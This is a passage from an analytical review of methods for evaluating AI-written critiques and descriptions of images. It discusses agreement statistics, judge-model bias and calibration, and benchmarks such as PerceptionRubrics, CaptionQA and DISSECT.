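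Research on summaries gives more reason to distinguish a text's likeness to human writing from its quality. In *References Matter*, three master's students rated summaries without knowing who had written them, and often scored the models' summaries above the human references. ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT scores had little or no correlation with the students' ratings of the models' summaries. The models' ROUGE rankings also changed with the choice of human reference. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such measures, cites an earlier experiment in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries, while reference-based measures tended to give higher scores to the other summaries.

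The correlation isn't always that poor. In *Lexara-RF* (2026), which evaluates chatbots that help people explore data in charts, human judgements correlated at 0.24 with ROUGE-L and 0.46 with BERTScore. Answers about a chart probably vary less in content than critiques of a photograph, so the correlations may be lower for critiques.

Likeness is still worth measuring for predicting how people will respond. A model that mentions composition, lighting and mood every time would be little help to a photographer who wants to know what forum users will notice first. For that purpose, the aspect counts are more informative than the similarity scores because they show which habits make the models' critiques differ from people's.

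How useful a critique is depends partly on the artist's skill. In *Artly*, Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang (2026) had 38 digital artists use a tool that gives AI feedback on their unfinished illustrations. Most found it helpful for learning and improving, but the most proficient artists wanted more specific and detailed comments. The experiment did not compare the feedback with comments from people, so it can't show which is better. It does suggest that a broad critique may help a beginner who doesn't know what to look for but bore an expert.

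Someone has to check a critique's statements against the image to find out whether they are accurate, and none of the similarity measures can do this. The Reddit judges saw the photographs but gave a single verdict on usefulness, so a fluent critique with one false statement could still win. Scoring accuracy separately requires a rubric and raters who know the subject, and it works only if those raters agree.

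## How far do experts and judge models agree on a critique's score?

Two raters can rank critiques in the same order and still give them very different scores. On a scale of 1 to 5, a strict judge might give three critiques of the plum painting 1, 2 and 3, while a lenient judge gives the same critiques 3, 4 and 5. A 3 is then the strict judge's highest score and the lenient judge's lowest.

### Weighted kappa and ICC

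Researchers often measure agreement on an ordered scale with weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) explains that a weighted kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. With linear weights, disagreement about a critique is the difference between its two scores in points. The judges in the example are always 2 points apart. Pairing their scores at random would also leave them 2 points apart on average, so the linear weighted kappa is 1 − 2/2 = 0. Quadratic weights square each difference. The average squared difference is 4 for the actual pairs and 5.33 for random pairs, so the quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 4/5.33 = 0.25.

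The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish a consistency version, which ignores a constant difference in leniency, from an absolute-agreement version, which treats it as error. For two raters, the absolute-agreement version is approximately

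ICC = 2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + squared difference between the means).

The covariance is positive if critiques that one judge scores highly tend to get high scores from the other. In the example, the covariance and both variances are 1, and the means are 2 points apart, so the ICC is 2 / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33.

| Measure | Value for the two judges |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1 |
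| ICC, consistency | 1 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.25 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0 |

The two judges rank the critiques identically, which is enough for choosing the better of two models. The choice of judge matters if the pass mark is 3, because one judge would pass only one critique and the other would pass all three. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions of the ICC when raters differ in leniency.

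### The rubric and the experts

In their study of 15 models, Yu and colleagues had each model critique 294 artworks from six traditions, in Chinese and English. This produced 4,405 critiques. Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the 15 models, acted as judge. It compared each critique with an expert's reference critique of the same work and gave five scores from 1 to 5:

- coverage: how many of the five levels the critique addresses
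- alignment: how well it fits the artwork's own tradition
- depth: how well it interprets symbolism, history and aesthetics
- accuracy: whether its facts are right
- quality: whether it is coherent

The overall score is the average of the five scores. One model's critique of *Farewell at Jingjiang*, a Ming dynasty painting by Shen Zhou, got 2.45 because its praise was generic, while the expert's critique named specific brush techniques and explained the conventions of farewell paintings. Yu and colleagues describe the reference critique as an anchor and not the only right answer, but a judge could still mark down a sound reading that the expert did not mention.

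Experts scored a separate set of 450 critiques on the same five dimensions, in half-point steps. In each of three pairs, both experts independently scored the same set of about 100 critiques, which gave 299 critiques with two sets of scores.

| Dimensions | Weighted kappa between experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and quality | 0.54 | 0.48–0.58 |
| Alignment, depth and accuracy | 0.35 | 0.31–0.39 |
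| All five | 0.43 | 0.39–0.45 |

Agreement is lowest on the dimensions that a critique test is supposed to add. These include accuracy, which is surprising because a date or an attribution is usually right or wrong. One expert might miss a wrong date that another catches, or both might catch it but deduct different numbers of points.

Experts agreed much more when they only had to mark which topics a critique covered. For VULCA-Bench, Yu and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.77 on a sample of 100, with 0.80 for visual and technical topics and 0.72 for symbolism, history and aesthetics. The 0.77 and the 0.43 aren't strictly comparable, since one task has two possible answers and the other has nine, but the gap is large. Two experts can easily agree that a critique mentions spirit resonance but disagree about whether its discussion of the topic is worthwhile.

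### Judge models against each other

Yu and colleagues compared eight judge models before choosing Claude Opus 4.5. Average scores ranged from 3.42 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.52 for GPT-4o, so the choice of judge could change a critique's score by more than a point. GPT-5.2 (3.76) and GPT-5-mini (3.65) both gave lower average scores than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.99), although Yu and colleagues describe OpenAI's models as lenient and Anthropic's as strict.

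The team also tried pairs of judges, hoping to average their scores, and found almost no absolute agreement:

| Pair of judges | ICC |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | −0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.2 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet | 0.12 |

The judges' incompatible scales, which Yu and colleagues give as the reason for the negative values, can't fully explain them. In the two-rater formula, a difference in leniency only makes the denominator larger, which pulls the ICC towards zero. The ICC is negative only if the covariance is, meaning that critiques that one judge scores higher tend to get lower scores from the other. A value of −0.06 could easily be noise, but a value of −0.50 on 150 critiques means that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 ranked them in roughly opposite orders.

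This result needs checking before anyone relies on it. Vanbelle and colleagues note that a negative weighted kappa can mean that one observer read the scale backwards, and matching scores to the wrong critiques could also produce a negative value. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5 was 0.67 points more lenient than Claude Opus 4.5 in the comparison of eight judges, but 0.75 points stricter in the paired test. With a 0.75-point gap between the averages, an ICC of −0.50 requires scores with a standard deviation of roughly 0.53 or more. In the comparison of eight judges, the two models' standard deviations were 0.18 and 0.23, too small for an ICC below about −0.13. Either the two experiments used very different critiques or settings, or one of the figures is wrong.

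Other judge models agreed more closely with Claude. When Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL score the critiques, it ranked the models in the same order as Claude did, though the comparison covered only five models. GLM-4V's scores had a lower rank correlation with Claude's (0.58).

### Keyword measures against the judge

The study also includes four automatic measures that need no judge. Yu and colleagues converted each to a scale from 1 to 5 and compared it with the judge's scores and, separately, with the experts' scores on the 450 critiques.

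| Measure | What it uses | ICC with the judge | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic coverage | Share of listed topics with a keyword match | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Vocabulary | Similarity to the tradition's word list | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Depth | Levels with a keyword match, higher levels counting more | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Language | Length up to 2,000 characters, number of sentences | −0.17 | 0.27 |

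The team concludes that automatic measures and judge scores measure different things. But the two columns use different statistics, and the ICC is a harsh test for a keyword count because it penalizes differences in scale. Topic coverage averaged 4.12 on the converted scale and the judge's coverage score averaged 3.27, so even a perfect match in ranking would have given an ICC well below 1. The correlations with the experts ignore such differences, and topic counts correlate moderately well with the experts' scores. This makes sense because a critique that addresses more of the listed topics is often better.

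### One judge and a calibration curve

Having found that pairs of judges disagreed, Yu and colleagues kept Claude Opus 4.5 as the only judge and adjusted its overall scores to lie closer to the experts'. This calibration uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

adjusted score = 1 + 4 / (1 + *e*^−(*aS* + *b*))

*S* is the judge's overall score. The researchers chose *a* and *b* to minimise the squared error on 295 of the 450 critiques and tested the curve on the other 155. The average error fell from 0.454 points to 0.446. The experts scored in steps of half a point, so the improvement is about one sixtieth of a step.

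Whether the remaining error of about one step is tolerable depends on how much the experts' scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.57, giving every critique the experts' average score would produce the same average error of 0.454.

Calibration also can't make the judge better at telling good critiques from bad ones. The calibration curve always rises, so it keeps critiques in the same order. The rank correlation between judge and experts was 0.450 before calibration and 0.449 after, a change that presumably comes from rounding. Calibration is useful when the scores themselves matter, for example for a pass mark, but not for ranking models by their critiques.

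An earlier version of the study used isotonic regression, which fits a flexible series of steps instead of an S-shaped curve. It cut the average error by 47.6% on the critiques used to fit it, but only by 5.2% on new ones. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from fitting the quirks of the first set.

The case for a single judge is weaker than Yu and colleagues suggest. When two judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement doesn't show which. Yu and colleagues treat the disagreement as a reason not to average the judges, and averaging two opposite rankings would cancel most of the information in both. But dropping GPT-5 only takes the disagreement out of the results and doesn't address its cause. It would be better to run all eight judges on the critiques that experts have scored, then keep the one whose ranking best matches the experts' or average several that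 each match reasonably well.

### How expert disagreement limits the match

A rank correlation of 0.45 between the judge and the experts looks poor, but the experts' own scores are unreliable, and no judge can predict random variation in them. Vanbelle and colleagues give the classical definition of reliability as the squared correlation between observed scores and true scores, where the true score is what remains after removing random error. It follows that

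highest possible correlation = √(judge's reliability × experts' reliability).

If one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.43, a judge that recovered the true scores perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.43, or 0.66, with them. Averaging two experts' scores raises the reliability to 2 × 0.43 / (1 + 0.43) = 0.60 and this correlation to 0.78. The table uses the experts' weighted kappas as estimates of reliability, which is reasonable if the kappas use quadratic weights.

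| Dimensions | Kappa | Limit against one expert | Limit against the average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and quality | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| All five | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Alignment, depth and accuracy | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

On these figures, Claude's 0.45 is about 60–70% of the highest agreement it could have reached. The limit for the overall score is probably somewhat higher than the table suggests, because averaging five dimensions cancels some of their random error.

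By the same reasoning, a judge that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other meets only a low standard. Two experts with a reliability of 0.43 would correlate at 0.43 with each other, while a perfect judge would correlate at 0.66 with either of them.

These limits assume that the kappas reflect random error. As the example with three critiques shows, weighted kappa can be low merely because one expert is stricter, and a difference in strictness doesn't limit rank correlations in the same way. In the earlier version of the study, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.756 with human scores, and BERTScore, which measures likeness to a reference critique, had one of 0.81. The BERTScore figure is above the limit of 0.78 for two experts, which suggests that the kappas understate how well the experts' rankings agreed. The experts may also have favoured critiques that resembled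 the references, because people with the same training had written the references.

Yu and colleagues set BERTScore aside partly because it needs a reference critique, but their judge used one too, so that objection applies to both. ROUGE-L, which counts shared words in order, reached only 0.13. The judge reached 0.756 here but 0.450 on the held-out critiques, a gap large enough that anyone who wants to use this judge should measure its agreement with experts again.

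### Higher scores for Western art

Thirteen of the 15 models got higher scores for their critiques of Western art. The team takes this as a sign of Western bias, but the gap could come from the models, the judge or the reference critiques. The models may write worse critiques of other traditions. The judge may understand those traditions less well, or reward a Western style of criticism. The reference critiques may also set a different standard for each tradition, because different specialists wrote them.

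Figures from the earlier version help somewhat to separate these explanations. Across all 15 models, critiques of Western art scored an average of 0.17 points higher than critiques of Chinese art. The gap was 0.52 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.20 points higher on Chinese art. The same judge scored every model against the same references, so the differences between models probably come from the critiques. GPT-4o seems to write weaker critiques of Chinese art than Gemini-3-Pro does, relative to their critiques of Western art. The average gap could still come from the judge or the references.

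To test how the judge affected the scores, the team had GPT-5 score 150 of the critiques. Claude gave Western art an average of 4.05 and Chinese art 3.84, while GPT-5 gave both 3.02. Yu and colleagues call this result non-contradictory because GPT-5 did not prefer Chinese art, but a gap that disappears with a different judge is evidence that the choice of judge affects the scores. GLM-4V also scored Western art higher, by 0.21.

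The team also drew five random samples with equal numbers of works from each tradition, and the gap appeared in all five, so the larger number of Western works isn't the cause. A biased judge or uneven references could still explain the gap, because either would affect a balanced sample just as much.

A model can write equally good critiques of Chinese and Western art and still mark other models' critiques of one tradition too harshly. The earlier version supports its choice of Claude Opus 4.5 as judge by citing the model's neutrality, since Claude's own critiques scored 3.78 for both traditions. Those scores don't show whether Claude judges other models' critiques evenly.

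Calibration does not remove such a bias either, although Yu and colleagues say it makes scores comparable across cultures. It applies the same curve to every tradition, so a Persian miniature and a Dutch still life whose critiques both got 3.8 from the judge get the same adjusted score. If the judge is too strict on Islamic art, its adjusted scores will still be too strict. In the earlier version, calibration increased the error for Islamic art by 6.5% and for Indian art by 6.4%, though the test set included only 18 critiques of Islamic art.

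The 450 expert-scored critiques offer a more direct check. If experts also score the models' critiques of Western art higher, the models are probably at fault, provided the experts for each tradition are equally strict. Researchers could test the judge by having it score critiques by human specialists without a reference. If it scored specialists writing about Chinese art lower than equally qualified specialists writing about Western art, it would probably be biased. If the gap between traditions stays the same without references, the references are less likely to be the cause. Yu and colleagues ran the judge without references on 152 critiques and found a correlation of 0.91 with its usual scores, but an overall correlation can be that high even if the gap between traditions changes.

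### Several criteria at once

A rubric with five dimensions is useful only if the judge can distinguish between them. A critique may be perceptive but wrong about a date, for example. In the earlier version of the art study, 182 critiques scored above 4 for quality but below 3 for accuracy, so Claude distinguished quality from accuracy at least some of the time.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models judge responses on one criterion at a time. For each of 425 prompts with images, the judge compares two model responses and chooses the better one on each criterion. The criteria for open-ended writing are completeness, use of visual details, freedom from invented content, expressiveness and clarity. Nine doctoral students in computer science provided the human choices, with three students comparing each pair. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.72 for open-ended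 writing and 0.81 for reasoning problems.

The best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with the human choices on every criterion for only 32.8% of the open-ended pairs and 53.2% of the reasoning pairs. On individual criteria for open-ended writing, it agreed 69.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each pair had between three and four criteria on average, so if its mistakes were independent, it would get all of them right about 30% of the time. The 32.8% score is therefore low mostly because the judge had to get several criteria right at once.

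Xiong and colleagues also deliberately made the test hard. They discarded pairs on which GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-3.7-Sonnet all agreed about overall quality, and mostly kept pairs in which different criteria favoured different responses. A judge would do better on ordinary pairs, where one response is often simply better.

No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 was best at detecting invented content in open-ended writing, at 75.7%, but scored only 58.6% on expressiveness, where GPT-4o led with 76.2%. Open models trained as judges did not consistently outperform the models they came from, though they made some gains in assessing whether a response used the image. Running o4-mini several times and taking a majority vote raised its share of fully correct open-ended pairs from 32.8% to 37.1%. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

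Across nine criteria, the best proprietary judge tended to be more accurate where the annotators agreed more (a correlation of 0.73). Nine points are too few for a precise estimate, but the positive direction matches what the limit on judge–expert correlations predicts.

A single overall score can also hide how much each criterion contributed to it. Oi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models*, collected 18,000 expert scores for model-written texts about images. For captions, a GPT-4o judge's overall scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.48 with the experts' scores for completeness and for correctness, but only 0.13 with those for conciseness. Having GPT-4o score five criteria separately and then combining the scores raised the correlation for conciseness to 0.23. This method picked the caption that experts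 liked best slightly more often (77.0% against 76.0%), but did worse on texts about documents (73.4% against 76.5%).

### Length and self-preference

If a judge gives little weight to conciseness, a model can pad its critiques without losing much of its score. Other results suggest that judges sometimes even reward length. When researchers asked models for shorter photo critiques, all four judge models chose them over human critiques less often. Multi-Crit provides little evidence about this bias, because Xiong and colleagues mostly kept pairs of similar length to avoid it.

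The art study suggests the opposite. The language measure in the table of automatic measures rises with a critique's length and number of sentences, and its ICC with Claude's quality score was −0.17. A negative ICC implies a negative covariance, so critiques that did better on this measure tended to get slightly lower quality scores from Claude. The measure correlated positively with the experts' scores, at 0.27. Judge models therefore don't always prefer long critiques, and human experts can prefer them too. Researchers can easily check for this preference by having a judge score full and shortened versions of the same critiques.

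Judges may also favour critiques that they wrote themselves. Yu and colleagues tested this with 90 critiques written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-VL-235B, and had all three models score each one. GPT-4o favoured its own critiques by 0.35 points and Qwen3-VL by 0.33, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked its own down by 0.53. Yu and colleagues report negligible bias, but the average is only 0.05 because these opposite biases nearly cancel out. A bias of a third of a point is large when the best models may be only a few tenths apart.

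The test also left out Claude Opus 4.5, which both judged the main study and competed in it. Sonnet 4's harsh scoring of itself is only weak evidence of how Opus 4.5 would score itself. A judge from a company with no model in the comparison would avoid the problem.

### Disagreement in medicine

Experts in other fields also disagree. Vanbelle and colleagues use an example in which experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. Two of the experts agreed on 23 recordings and were one category apart on the other ten. Their weighted kappa is 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic ones, both well above the art experts' 0.43. In all ten disagreements, the same expert chose the more serious category, so the two differed in how severely they judged the recordings but never ranked any two in opposite orders.

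Judge models can disagree badly about medical answers too. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, two AI raters scored four models' answers to clinical cases. The ICC was 0.15 for all the answers together, but between −0.15 and 0.05 for each model separately. These values are low partly because some models' answers nearly all got high scores. The ICC depends on how much the answers' scores vary, so two raters who score almost everything near the top can have an ICC close to zero even if their scores for each answer differ only slightly. The same effect may lower the measured agreement on art critiques if most of them are similarly competent.

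Counting specific errors could make some of the disagreement easier to resolve. Radiologists can do this with an AI-written report on a chest X-ray, counting errors such as a missed fracture, an invented one or a finding in the wrong lung instead of giving a general mark for accuracy. They may still disagree about whether a small omission matters, but they can point to each error and discuss it. Art experts could do the same with errors in a critique, such as calling the plum painting a watercolour or placing it in the wrong dynasty. An error count would help less with a critique that is factually correct but contains no interesting observations about the painting.

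## Can right-or-wrong checks cover what free writing shows?

An evaluator can let a model write freely and still score the text with right-or-wrong checks instead of general marks such as "3 out of 5 for accuracy". For each image, someone prepares a list of short statements about the text, such as "The critique identifies the plant as plum blossom" or "The critique does not mention a bird". A judge model then marks each statement true or false. The model being tested never sees the list, so it has to bring up each fact itself. Raters should also agree more often than they do on general marks, as the art experts did when they only marked which topics a critique covered.

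### PerceptionRubrics: one missed fact, no points

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) built *PerceptionRubrics* on this idea. It has 1,038 crowded images, including street scenes, tax forms, screenshots and artworks, and 10,718 criteria, about ten per image. The model being tested describes each image, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, marks each criterion as met or not met. The judge reads only the description and the criteria, so the scores depend on the criteria being right.

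To make the reference descriptions, the team had GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and ByteDance's Seed-1.8 each describe every image. The three models then compared the descriptions with the image, ranked them and rewrote them, for up to two rounds. If the models agreed on one best description, human annotators checked and corrected it; otherwise, the team discarded the image. The finished descriptions average 770 words.

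Gemini-3-Pro then generated two lists of criteria. The 4,053 "must-right" criteria, about four per image, cover essential facts. For the 6,665 "easy-wrong" criteria, it compared the reference with descriptions by other models and turned their mistakes into checks. For a photograph of a vegetable display, one must-right criterion is that the description mentions vegetables. The easy-wrong criteria include identifying the broccoli in the bottom-left corner and not mentioning any people.

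The score for one image is

*S* = *G* × (easy-wrong criteria met / easy-wrong criteria listed),

where *G* is 1 if the description meets every essential criterion and 0 if it misses any. A description that meets all four essential criteria and five of six easy-wrong ones scores 83%. If it misses one essential criterion, it scores zero, whatever else it gets right. This gate has a clear benefit: an empty text meets every criterion of the form "must not mention people", so without the gate a model could collect points by writing almost nothing.

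The gate also makes small error rates look large. If a model meets each of four essential criteria 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it meets all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With eight criteria, that falls to 43%, so splitting the same facts into more criteria lowers the score. The judge's mistakes compound in the same way, so a judge that wrongly rejects 2% of correct statements will fail about 8% of the descriptions that deserve to pass a four-criterion gate.

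The table shows results for six of the 25 models. The fourth column gives the expected pass rate if a model's misses were independent, given an average of 3.9 essential criteria per image.

| Model | Essential criteria met | Images with all of them met | Expected if independent | Easy-wrong criteria met | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 95.6% | 82.9% | 84% | 84.7% | 70.1% |
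| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 95.5% | 84.0% | 84% | 82.8% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.6% | 78.9% | 77% | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 78.2% | 76% | 69.3% | 55.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.5% | 72.2% | 71% | 71.0% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 70.0% | 32.3% | 25% | 36.0% | 12.6% |

For the stronger models, the drop from the second column to the third is almost exactly what independent errors would produce. Wei and colleagues call this drop a "reliability gap" and read it as a sign that models recognise separate facts without a coherent understanding of the image, but the stronger models' results can be explained without assuming a further weakness in combining facts. GPT-4o's drop is smaller than independent errors would produce, presumably because its errors tend to fall on the same difficult images.

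The gate changes the scores far more than the ranking. If every criterion counted equally and there were no gate, Seed-2.0-Lite would score about 89% and GPT-4o about 49%, but the order of the 25 models would hardly change (rank correlation 0.98). A gated score is useful for estimating how often someone could rely on a description, but it isn't needed to choose the best model.

A gate for critiques would have to be limited to facts on which the interpretation depends. Wei and colleagues justify their gate with the example of a financial table, where one invented digit is a failure. A critique of the plum painting, however, may still be well worth reading if it gets the date slightly wrong. Mistaking the plum for a cherry is a more serious error, because the account of the symbolism then starts from the wrong plant.

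### How good is the evidence for PerceptionRubrics?

Wei and colleagues checked their PerceptionRubrics scores against human opinion using Vision Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between models' answers about images. PerceptionRubrics ranked five models in the same order as Vision Arena, with a correlation of 0.916 between the scores. Two older description tests, DOCCI and DetailCaps, agreed less well with Vision Arena.

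A perfect match for five models would happen by chance once in 120 times, so this is probably not luck. The test is still easy to pass, because the five models range from the 2024 GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and a benchmark could rank them correctly even if many of its individual verdicts were wrong. Having people mark a sample of the criteria themselves would be more informative. The check with a second judge is also lenient, because the three models compared were at least 15 points apart. GPT-5.5 ranked them in the same order as GPT-OSS-120B did, though it scored descriptions about 6 points higher.

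A bigger worry is that the team discarded every image on which the three describing models disagreed. This removed images that these models find hard or ambiguous. It kept any that all three misread in the same way, unless an annotator caught the mistake in a very long text. A model from another company would lose points for reading such an image correctly.

Seed-2.0-Lite scored highest, followed by three Gemini models with 68.8–69.9%. All four come from two of the three model families that wrote the references, and Gemini-3-Pro, in fourth place, also wrote the criteria. The next model, Qwen3.6-Plus, is more than 6 points behind. But Seed-1.8 helped write the references and scored only 54.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 60.8% and 55.2% although GPT-5.2 also helped write them. Sharing a family with a reference writer is not enough for a high score, but it may still add a few points.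 Scoring the models against human-written references for a sample of images, including discarded ones, would show whether the Gemini models keep their lead.

Some of the scores may also reflect how much a model writes. GPT-5.5 met nearly as many essential criteria as GPT-5.4 (93.2% against 93.6%) but fewer easy-wrong ones (69.3% against 74.9%). The judge's instructions count a missing detail as a failure, just like a wrong one, so a model that leaves out minor details loses points even if everything it writes is correct. Wei and colleagues found little correlation between length and score within the descriptions of Gemini-3.1-Pro (−0.08) or Kimi-K2.6 (0.17). However, these correlations compare one model's descriptions of different images, and a crowded image both needs more words and offers more chances to go wrong. They don't show whether a wordier model has an advantage on the same image.

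PerceptionRubrics deliberately leaves out most cultural knowledge. The instructions for easy-wrong criteria exclude names, so a model that describes a game character's appearance correctly loses no points for not recognising the character. For natural scenes, the instructions for essential criteria replace "Golden Retriever" with "dog". Under rules like these, the criteria for the plum painting would include flowers on a branch, and possibly the ink, but not plum blossom or resilience. Seed-2.0-Lite's 72.6% on the "Creative & Cultural" images therefore mostly measures how well it sees what is in them. This limit is reasonable for a test of perception, and a test of critiques could use the same format with criteria about symbols and dynasties.

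### Criteria that leave room for judgement

For *MLLM-Bench*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025) had volunteers write the criteria by hand. Its 420 questions about images test abilities from recognising a mushroom to writing code for a game, and each question has one to three criteria. Some criteria give an exact answer, such as a cactus being in row 2, column 6. Others give a range, such as 165–175 cm for the height of a woman pictured between the basketball players Yao Ming and Shaquille O'Neal.

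The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is given the image, the question, the criteria and two answers, and picks the better one. One answer always comes from LLaVA-v1.5-13B, the baseline. In the height example, one model estimated 3 feet and the other "around 5 feet or less". Both fall short of 165 cm, so a pass-or-fail check would give both zero, but the judge could still prefer the closer estimate.

On a sample of 252 comparisons, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the majority of four students 88.0% of the time with the criteria and 82.8% without them. The gain was smaller against each student separately, at 0.5 to 4.4 points. When GPT-4 judged from a written caption instead of the image, the criteria did not help (80.5% agreement with them, 81.2% without). A few handwritten criteria seem to help a judge that can see the image, but they are not a substitute for seeing it.

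Some of the criteria are guidelines, not facts. In one example, someone has added a squirrel to a photograph. One criterion states that the squirrel is the edit, which a judge can mark right or wrong. Under another, the judge evaluates the explanation of how the squirrel gives the edit away. The second kind of criterion is closer to what a critique needs, but it requires the kind of judgement on which art experts agreed only weakly when they scored critiques from 1 to 5.

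### Answering questions from a description

Evaluators can test what a reader could learn from a description instead of listing what it should contain. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image. The model being tested describes each image without being given the questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answers them using only the description.

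For most questions, the answering model can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption", which earns 1/*K* + 0.05 points, where *K* is the number of ordinary options. With four options it earns 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 expected from a guess, so a caption loses fewer points for leaving out a detail than for getting it wrong. An empty caption could therefore score about 30% on four-option questions, which is the baseline for reading the results.

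Proprietary models scored 9.2–16.4% lower when they answered from their own descriptions of an image than when they answered from the image itself, and open models scored 11–32.4% lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B were about a point apart on standard image questions, but the gap between such models could reach 32% when they answered from their descriptions. A model's accuracy on questions about an image is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will include in a description.

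This is one of the few results that bear directly on how well a model chooses what to mention, because the model writes the caption without seeing the questions. The test still doesn't reward good selection in a critic's sense. Yang and colleagues write that a caption should capture what matters for its intended use, but their default prompt, "Describe this image in detail", doesn't specify one. Since 50 questions follow, the safest approach is to mention everything. The answering model also sees the options, so it can pick the right one from a vague description, as in the video tests.

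The procedure also works with existing question sets. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) applies it to tests of reading text, documents and charts, always with the same answering model.

*DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its test has 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions at secondary-school level. Each model describes the image, then answers from that description with the image removed. Open models scored higher this way than with the image, by an average of about 8 points in chemistry and 6 in biology. The three proprietary models gained less than one point. The table shows the chemistry scores and two control experiments.

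| Model | Image | Own description only | Image, reasoning step by step | Own description and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 72.0% | 74.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8% | 69.4% | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 50.3% | 58.7% | 52.1% | 51.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 28.4% | 38.9% | 29.4% | 28.9% |

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that the open models extract the information they need but fail to use it when they reason directly from the image. The controls suggest that describing the image first does more than give a model extra time to reason. Step-by-step reasoning recovered only part of the gain, and most of the gain disappeared when the model received the image along with its description. It is unclear why adding the image makes the description less useful.

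The figures need an independent rerun because the gains in chemistry are surprisingly uniform. All three proprietary models gained exactly 0.8 points from describing first and exactly 3.4 from step-by-step reasoning.

The results of CaptionQA and DISSECT are compatible, because DISSECT gives the model the question before it describes the image. In the paper's example, the model was asked to identify a circled group of atoms and wrote that the circle highlighted the –OH group, which nearly answers the question. DISSECT therefore shows that writing can help a model use visual information when the question specifies what to look for. A model writing a critique has to work out what to look for without such a question, and CaptionQA suggests that models lose information under that condition.

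### Matching a free answer to a known one

Short answers without options are easier to check than descriptions, but evaluators still have to decide which wordings count. The simplest method is a list of accepted synonyms. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) extended its lists after putting the questions to doctoral-level participants aloud. This is sensible because people find valid wordings that a question writer didn't think of. But if only people's wordings go onto the list, a model that phrases a correct answer differently still loses the point, which makes the comparison with people unfair.

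A judge model can accept wordings that aren't on any list. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) scores its questions this way, which let its developers write harder versions of each question without writing plausible wrong options. Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy fell from 39.8% on the original questions to 15.2% on the versions that depended most on the image. However, the scores then depend on the judge's strictness, which shifted them so much in the video tests.

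Critiques are even harder to match to expected claims. For example, the expected claim might be that plum blossom stands for resilience, while a critic writes that these flowers "open while the snow is still falling, as the painter's friends in exile would have understood". Most readers would accept that as a match, but a strict judge might not, because the critic never says what the flowers stand for.

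### The same facts, asked again

All these checks usually score a single text or answer, which the model might have got right by luck. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google address this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on every repeated run.

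The five best of the 18 models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but passed an average of 85.8% of the families (range 80.5–92.4%). All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures come from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

The drop is smaller than it would be if errors were scattered at random. If the measure uses four runs of each prompt, as its notation implies, a model must answer correctly 16 times to pass a family. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 61% of families. The leaders pass 86%, so their errors cluster in particular families.

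Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. The largest categories were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text.

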